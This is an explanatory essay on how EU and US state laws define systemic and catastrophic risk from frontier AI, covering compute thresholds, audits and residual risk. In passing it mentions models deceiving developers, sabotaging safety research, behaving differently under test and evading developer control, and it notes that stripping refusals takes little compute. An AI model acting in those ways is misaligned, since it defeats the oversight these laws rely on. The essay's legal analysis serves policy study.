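# Systemic risk from frontier AI in law: how it is defined, and what risk remains without a full audit

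## What do systemic risk, residual risk and audit mean?

Systemic risk, in European Union law, is the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2024 the EU and several American states have passed laws about this danger, which the American laws call catastrophic risk. The laws rely mostly on the companies that build the models. Typically a company must assess the risk, publish an account of how it manages it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Most of the laws do not require an independent audit.

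A dispute in California shows what this means in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) had taken effect a month earlier. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report summarising its safety assessments, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI had published both. Its framework called for special safeguards on any model with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the high cybersecurity risk level.

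A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards apply only if a model can also work on its own over long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests for the last claim, along with the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The public can compare the wording of the two published documents, but SB 53 gives it no right to examine the tests or question the experts, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

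### Why lawmakers regulate the model

SB 53 applies to OpenAI because of what the company built, regardless of how customers use it. Many other laws regulate only particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. SB 53 goes further because of how companies make AI products. A model is a program that learns from data. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. The EU's AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and if others can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT meet this definition, but a chess program does not.

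*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for rules on the model itself, which is that training fixes what a model can do, every system built on the model inherits those abilities, and no single application reveals them all. Its example is sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, yet the images can appear in any country where people use the model. A regulator who supervises one photo app therefore acts after training has already set the model's abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that one improvement to a model benefits all the products that depend on it, and that an audit of a firm building on a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

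A fair objection to rules on models is that many harms depend on where somebody installs a model, which its developer may not know. Brundage and colleagues themselves want separate checks on high-risk uses. Rules on models make most sense where the harm depends on an ability that few models have, such as finding unknown flaws in software. They do much less to prevent harm from a bank that uses an ordinary model badly.

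Lawmakers have mostly defined the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single arithmetical steps such as a multiplication. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations every second a little over three years. In the American state laws, a general-purpose model above that threshold is a frontier model, and a company that develops one and has annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer, which bears the fullest duties. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best, because abilities bear more directly on risk than computation does. They are probably right about the risk, but a company can count its operations more easily than it can rank its model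 against everybody else's.

### Where "systemic risk" comes from

The term "systemic risk" is older than frontier AI, and its meaning has changed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that economists settled on the term in the 1980s and 1990s, partly from studying the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked for guidance on which institutions could cause such damage. A joint reply came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators.

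The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that (i) comes from an impairment of all or part of the financial system and (ii) could seriously damage the real economy, meaning the production and trade that finance serves. A collapse in share prices is therefore systemic if it weakens banks so that they cut their lending, but not if it only makes people feel poorer and spend less, even if the economy suffers badly. The definition reflects a problem of incentives, since each bank looks after its own balance of risk and return and has little reason to consider what its failure would cost everyone else.

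The three bodies proposed judging an institution's importance by its size, whether others could replace its services, and its links to the rest of the system. They expected importance to be a matter of degree and to change with the state of the economy. They also warned that very specific criteria would tempt firms to game them, and that a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions could miss real threats. A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations draws the same kind of line between AI models.

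The EU brought the phrase to the internet with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four categories of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

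The Act contains this list but no general definition. A risk can count even if nothing breaks down, and critics whom Hacker and colleagues cite ask whether the "system" is the platform, its recommendation software or the wider digital world. The Act keeps only the banking idea's concern with spread, which now means spread from one user to millions of others.

The AI Act changed the meaning of "systemic risk" again, to large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but these four get most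 of the attention.

Readers who know the scientific literature can easily misread the law, because "systemic risk" can mean something different in each. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and malfunctions include loss of control, so these two categories cover nearly everything on the Code's list. Bengio and colleagues keep "systemic" for the effects of widespread deployment on society, and they discuss two: disruption of the labour market and the erosion of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. They note that their usage conflicts with the AI Act's. In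 their glossary, systemic risks do not come directly from what AI can do, whereas under the Act they do.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act is wrong to tie its definition of systemic risk to the abilities of single models, because this discards the focus in finance research on how parts of a system interact. The departure from that older idea is hard to dispute, since a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen does not need any system to fail. Still, the Act keeps one part of it, because a systemic risk must be able to spread from the model into the products built on it. Legislators are also free to attach duties to the dangers that worry them most, even if they borrow the term "systemic risk" from finance to do so.

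### Risk before and after safeguards

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards are in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards, including the chance that the safeguards are missing or weaker than their owner claims.

Suppose a chemical plant keeps a tank of chlorine near a town. Without safeguards, the chance of a leak reaching the houses is 1 in 100 each year, which is the inherent risk. The owner then reports installing an automatic valve that stops nine out of ten such leaks, which would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000. This lower figure is the residual risk if the valve is there and works.

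The people in the town have never seen the valve. Suppose they think there is a one in five chance that it is broken or was never installed. Based on what they know, the yearly chance of a leak reaching them is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028, or about 1 in 360, which is nearly three times the owner's figure. If an inspector finds the valve in good order, the town can rely on the owner's lower figure, though the actual chance of a leak hasn't changed. If the inspector finds it broken, the owner can repair it, which lowers the actual chance of a leak.

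AI developers use safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or running software that monitors for misuse. But Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The bigger difference from the chlorine tank is that the risk before safeguards is also uncertain. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. OpenAI could not directly measure the one ability on which its decision about GPT-5.3-Codex depended.

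### Disclosure, evaluation and audit

Three activities can reduce this uncertainty. The simplest is disclosure, in which the developer publishes what it has done and found, and SB 53 relies on it heavily. Disclosure gives critics information they can use, and the Midas Project would have had no case without it. But the developer chooses what to disclose. Brundage and colleagues complain that public documents seldom give the exact conditions of a test, or show whether the company softened or left out bad results. They think more openness would help only to a limited extent, because some details could help attackers if published and others take an expert to interpret.

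A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer or an outside group may run it. Outsiders usually get black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. A model evaluation does not examine the company itself, including how well it guards the model against theft, how its staff use unreleased versions, and who overruled whom before a launch.

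An audit also covers those matters. It is an examination against a stated standard by an independent party with access to non-public information. The *International AI Safety Report* glossary also allows for audits that an organisation carries out on itself, but the stricter sense is the useful one for deciding what outsiders can rely on. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also read internal records, interview staff and confirm particular claims, such as a figure for training computation.

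*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions an auditor can ask. Compliance is whether a company does what its framework promises, and adequacy is whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to deal with the risk. (The paper uses "review" when the standard is one a company has set for itself, and keeps "audit" for more formal checks, typically against the law.) In the GPT-5.3-Codex affair, the compliance question was whether OpenAI's framework required the extra safeguards for this model. The adequacy question was whether it is wise to go without them when nobody can measure autonomy well. OpenAI could be right that its framework didn't require the safeguards and still be wrong to go without them.

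If an audit checks only compliance, a company with a modest plan therefore passes more easily than one with a demanding plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar complaint about SB 53. In his account, the law asks companies only to adopt a plan of their choice, follow it until they change it, and be honest about it. Compliance is still worth checking, because a good plan doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores it. Adequacy is harder to check because it has to be judged against a standard from outside the company, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing cannot work without meaningful standards.

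"Audit-light" is a convenient label, not a legal term, for rules that rely on disclosure, reporting and penalties and don't require a full independent audit. Legislative staff used similar language when they told the California State Assembly that SB 53 "takes a very light-touch approach". Such rules can still allow for verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

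A law about auditors does not always require companies to hire one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors. A requirement for companies to undergo independent testing and verification was still a proposal two months later, when Newsom released recommendations that the state impose one and set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

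## How does EU law define systemic risk, and which models does it cover?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

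The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so for now they are the best indication of which models the law covers.

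### The three parts of the definition

"Specific" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. Under the first, a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be unique to the most advanced models. Very little qualifies, because older and weaker models also give some help with cyberattacks. Under the second, the most advanced models only need to have the capability behind the risk, such as the ability to write text. Almost anything qualifies, including invented facts and biased hiring advice. They settle, a little reluctantly, on a reading between these, in which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than weaker models do. For example, if an old model gives a would-be poisoner some help with chemistry and a new one gives far more, the extra danger makes the risk systemic.

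On this reading, a severe danger is not a systemic risk if it is about equally severe in old and new models. For example, if every model on the market marked down job applicants over fifty, the harm could be enormous, but it would not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The reference to the EU's market may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its internal market. A narrow reading would limit systemic risk to economic damage. Hacker and colleagues call this reading outdated and prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of what constitutes the market, since EU law builds the market out of legal rules. They admit that the wording does not settle the question, because it seems to require a market impact as well as harm to rights. The choice of reading matters a good deal for a model that spreads lies about thousands of private people, which could ruin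 lives without showing up in trade figures. The gravest dangers, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on the power grid, would disrupt trade on any reading.

The requirement that a risk can spread along the value chain excludes the least. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose only if others can integrate it into a variety of systems, so nearly every model the Act might cover could pass its faults on to those systems.

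### Advanced compared with what?

Article 3(64) completes the definition by describing high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" have shown, according to the annotated copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The standard is therefore relative, as the European Commission openly accepts. The Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

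Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem. As new models appear, older ones can lose their classification even though their dangers and uses haven't changed. They add that if progress stalls, nobody will be able to tell which models count as the most advanced.

The problem seems worse for new models of modest ability than for old models. Suppose one company notifies the Commission of a leading model in 2026, and another company trains a model with the same abilities in 2029. The later model could help a terrorist as much as the earlier one, but its abilities are ordinary by then, so its developer can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The first company cannot get its model reclassified as easily, because Article 52 lets a developer make that argument along with its notification and offers later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated by its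 own decision.

A threshold that moves as models advance has some merit. If dozens of models already offer an ability, one more adds little danger, and a regulator with limited staff may do better to watch the newest ones. This argument assumes that society has adapted to the ability, but the Act does not require anyone to check whether it has.

### How a model comes under the rules

The first step is to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission found it impossible to list the tasks such a model must be able to perform, so it uses an indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs solely to transcribe speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, even though it meets the indicator. A smaller model that does not meet the indicator is still general-purpose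 if it proves unusually versatile.

The Act covers a developer outside the EU once it places its model on the EU market. Models with systemic risk do not get the Act's exemptions for free, open-source models. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, so if a developer goes on to sell the model, its duties begin before release.

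Under Article 51, a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs in total.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its computing use in case the model reaches the threshold later.

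The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been misleading.

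The Commission will not exempt a model on the argument that its existing or planned safeguards make it safe. It classifies models by inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards, and considers the residual risk that remains after them only later, when it looks at how the developer is managing the danger. Hacker and colleagues lean the other way, and suggest that a top model with near-perfect guardrails might not present systemic risk. The Commission's approach is surely better where no auditor has examined the safeguards, because otherwise a developer could use an unproven claim about a safeguard to escape the duty to test it.

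The second route, designation, is for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. Annex XIII of the Act sets the criteria for designation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the legislators' explanation of the Act, they include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

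Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give the required notification. In that case the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the developer may face a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* sets out the full procedure, which also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

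It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model with unremarkable capabilities only because hundreds of millions of people use it. Article 51 suggests that it could, since an equivalent "impact" is enough. But if Hacker and colleagues are right that a designated model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and wide use alone would not be enough.

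### What changed in July 2026

The EU's 2026 revision of the AI Act did not change these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out all 43 points of amendment, and none of them alters the definitions in Articles 3(63) to 3(65), the procedure in Articles 51 and 52, or Annex XIII. The revision postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on how people use AI.

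The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, which leaves it wide discretion over when to act. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, so no delegated act had changed it by that date.

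CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, criticized the original Omnibus proposal for not raising what it called an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The final law did not raise the threshold either.

### Counting the operations

For many language models, developers can estimate training computation from two numbers. The Commission's guidelines give the approximation

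C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. The 6 comes from the way these models learn. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again.

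Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. A model of the same size would reach the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the 10^26 in the American state laws. A model can therefore be subject to the EU's fullest duties and still fall outside SB 53.

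Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed would reach 10^25 FLOPs in just over three weeks.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than the multiplication. As a general rule, developers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate private training data, even data they later discard. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had the 405-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion of its training tokens. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or about 4 × 10^24. The total rises to roughly 1.04 × 10^25,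 just over the threshold of 10^25. If the same text were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the computation used to generate it, and the identical model would fall below the threshold.

The developer does not have to count the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model in either case. The Commission excludes the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, the technique of teaching a smaller model from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability even though very little of the parent's training compute counts toward its total.

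The developer makes the estimate. It must document its assumptions, and the estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

Computation also determines who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The Commission uses as an indicator whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is more than the EU threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet this test today. A modified model that meets it counts as having systemic risk if the original did. The indicator is a poor guide to safety because removing a model's refusals can take only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

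### Four named risks, and the rights left off the list

The Act's definition is open-ended. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", and states that the list is incomplete. A developer cannot test for everything on an incomplete list, so the Code of Practice narrows it.

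According to Hacker and colleagues, an appendix to the Code first lists five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It repeats the essential features from Article 3(65) and adds others that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, such as how fast the harm unfolds and how hard it is to reverse. It then lists the four specified risks, which range from chemical and biological weapons to harmful manipulation. The Code also has rules for deciding how much of a risk is acceptable.

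The list is a compromise between two camps that disagreed during drafting about what kind of danger the law should address. One wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers to society or human survival. The other wanted equal concern for fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, arguing that these harms may be more likely to happen now and may affect many vulnerable people. However, wider coverage would have left developers less certain of their duties and the cost of meeting them. The first camp got most of what it wanted. Fundamental rights appear among the five broad types, but of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation relates to them, and only slightly.

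One of the Code's measures requires signatories to look for other systemic risks through a structured process that covers all five types. A signatory that found a serious threat to fundamental rights would therefore have to treat it as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will happen much in practice. Their doubt is reasonable, since a company looking for unspecified risks also decides how hard to look. The Code matters more because, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant developers have signed it.

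The Commission has since used broader language than the Code. When it announced the start of enforcement at the end of July 2026, its examples of systemic risk were the Code's four plus "threats to fundamental rights", according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. A press statement does not amend the Code, but this one gives companies reason not to treat the four as a complete list.

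The Act itself makes it hard to add discrimination to the list. Hacker and colleagues read "specific" to mean that a risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. That is easy to believe of cyberattacks but harder to show for discrimination, because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one, or more so. The best argument for adding discrimination would be that people hand more decisions to more capable models, so the same bias does more damage. That may well be true, but it needs evidence. The drafters of the Code could have done more for fundamental rights, but the Act's definition made that harder.

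### Is the definition circular?

Together, these provisions can look circular. A risk is systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and capabilities are high-impact if they match those of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines also allow a developer to show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. None of these steps requires anyone to show that the most advanced models are dangerous.

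The definition is not logically circular, because "the most advanced models" are real products that anyone can compare with a new model on benchmarks. Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact and an ability to spread. Hacker and colleagues insist that these are separate conditions, which makes high-impact capabilities necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient.

In practice those extra conditions have little influence on which models the law covers. A developer can concede that its model is highly capable and still argue that it presents no systemic risk, but the Commission has ruled out safeguards as a reason, and it is hard to think of many others. The classification identifies which developers must assess their models, and those assessments are supposed to produce any evidence of danger. This is a defensible way to regulate a risk that nobody can yet measure well, but the name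 "model with systemic risk" is misleading because a model classified this way may turn out to pose very little.

Hacker and colleagues would fix this by having the Act define systemic risk by its effects, whichever model causes them, and separately state which models carry the extra duties. The second rule could use computation, benchmark scores, release dates or company size, and legislators could justify it on practical grounds, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement. This seems right, because legislators could keep the current threshold without implying that smaller models cannot do large-scale harm. The paper's counterexample is that people make fake nude pictures of real women with image models that are often nowhere near the frontier.

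### Is computation a poor measure of danger?

The Commission itself calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and distillation transfers capabilities to models trained with few operations. A model can also improve by using more computation on each answer, which does not count as training. Hacker and colleagues also object that a small model embedded in critical infrastructure could do more damage than a huge one that society hardly relies on. The number of training operations does not show where people use a model.

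The main argument for using training computation as the threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before the model exists. Benchmarks need a finished model, or a forecast of one, and the full range of a model's abilities may only become clear once people are using it, as the legislators acknowledged in *Recital 111* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They wanted the threshold to be a first approximation, which the Commission would adjust over time and supplement with direct measures of capability. Computation also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, so one number can account for both.

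A rough threshold is tolerable if its mistakes can be corrected, but the Act is much better at correcting false positives than false negatives. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has every reason to contest the classification and holds all the evidence it needs, while the developer of a dangerous model below it has no such incentive to correct the mistake. The Act does classify any model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But until a delegated act adds other triggers, the Commission's guidelines require notification only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOPs or when a developer makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

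CCIA's proposal to raise the threshold would catch fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. Capability benchmarks, which Article 51 already allows the Commission to add, would be a better remedy because a developer could then have to report a model that met one, however little computation its training took. Without such benchmarks, the Commission can designate a small but highly capable model only after learning about it from its scientific panel, a complaint or its own research.

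## How do American laws define catastrophic risk?

In American state laws on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. California's legislature settled on this wording in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted it almost word for word, and a bill in Congress uses most of it.

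### California's vetoed bill

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Its central term was "critical harm", which a model had to have caused or "materially enabled". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted largely on its own, if its actions would be a crime when done by a person. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

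An early draft, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, instead used the term "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to enable such harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. Later drafts dropped that comparison from the main definition and kept only a narrower version, an exclusion for public information.

SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the ban's scope depended heavily on how the bill defined critical harm. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes amendments that would have let a state body update that coverage from 2027.

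Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply equally to SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 has the same computing threshold and also takes no account of the setting. The two bills differ mainly in the duties attached to the definition, which would have helped determine what a company could release under SB 1047 but mostly determines what it must assess and report under SB 53.

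### The wording of SB 53

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a developer's work with a frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's September text, gives the rest. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

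- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

To count as catastrophic under the statute, a risk has to meet the harm threshold and also follow one of these routes. A model that could escape its developer's control without endangering many people or much property therefore does not pose a catastrophic risk. Summaries can obscure this, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* does by joining the harm figures and the three routes with "or".

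The law sets how large the harm must be but not how likely. The New York and Illinois statutes repeat the phrase "foreseeable and material" and define neither word. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, but the wording does not settle whether so small a chance is "material". A one in two chance of an accident that kills 40 people is not a catastrophic risk, because the death toll is too low.

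A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. Because the definition refers to storage and use, it also covers a model stolen from the company's servers and one that staff use internally before release. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify.

An earlier draft was broader in most respects. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a model stole $1,000 from each of 1.2 million people over six months, for a total of $1.2 billion, the July draft would clearly have covered the thefts as a scheme. Under the final law, the state would have to argue that six months of thefts are one incident.

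The cyberattack route also became narrower. The July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final law covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model at every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside that route, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered the same attack if the model had supplied precise instructions and the damage was large enough.

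The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, which widened the bill. The September analysis lists the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but gives no reason for this one.

The staff did explain the choice of routes. After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts, which advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The staff argued that each listed route had previously required an expert's knowledge. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user in making one. The argument works well for weapons and hacking, but it doesn't explain the third route, because evading a developer's control was never something human experts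 did with a search engine.

### What the exclusions remove

SB 53 also excludes some risks that would otherwise fit the definition. The July draft had no such exclusions, but legislators had added them by 5 September.

The first exclusion covers information that is already public. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this excluded a great deal, because ordinary people could already get nearly all existing information from capable models that the bill did not cover. SB 53's exclusion is narrower. The information must be publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model). A company therefore can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by showing that a rival's chatbot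 gives the same advice. Instructions compiled from fifty journal articles probably fall outside the exclusion too, since their form is not much like that of the articles.

Under the exclusion for equity, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. If a model's attack on an airline destroyed $300 million worth of equipment and data, and the airline's market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count, which is well below the threshold. This seems sensible, because otherwise a modest attack could qualify as a catastrophe merely because investors panicked.

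The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include a lawful military cyberattack. Finally, it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### New York changes its definition

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025), with a definition closer to SB 1047's. The act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon, or through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This covered far more crimes than the four that SB 53 names, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident.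 However, the act did not separately cover harm from a model evading control.

The original RAISE Act had a demanding test of causation for harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The conduct also had to be preventable or mitigable, within reason, through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. Under SB 53, it is enough that the developer's work created a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, a terrorist making a nerve agent with a model's help. Under the original RAISE Act, the developer could have argued that such terrorism, though possible, was hardly a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot.

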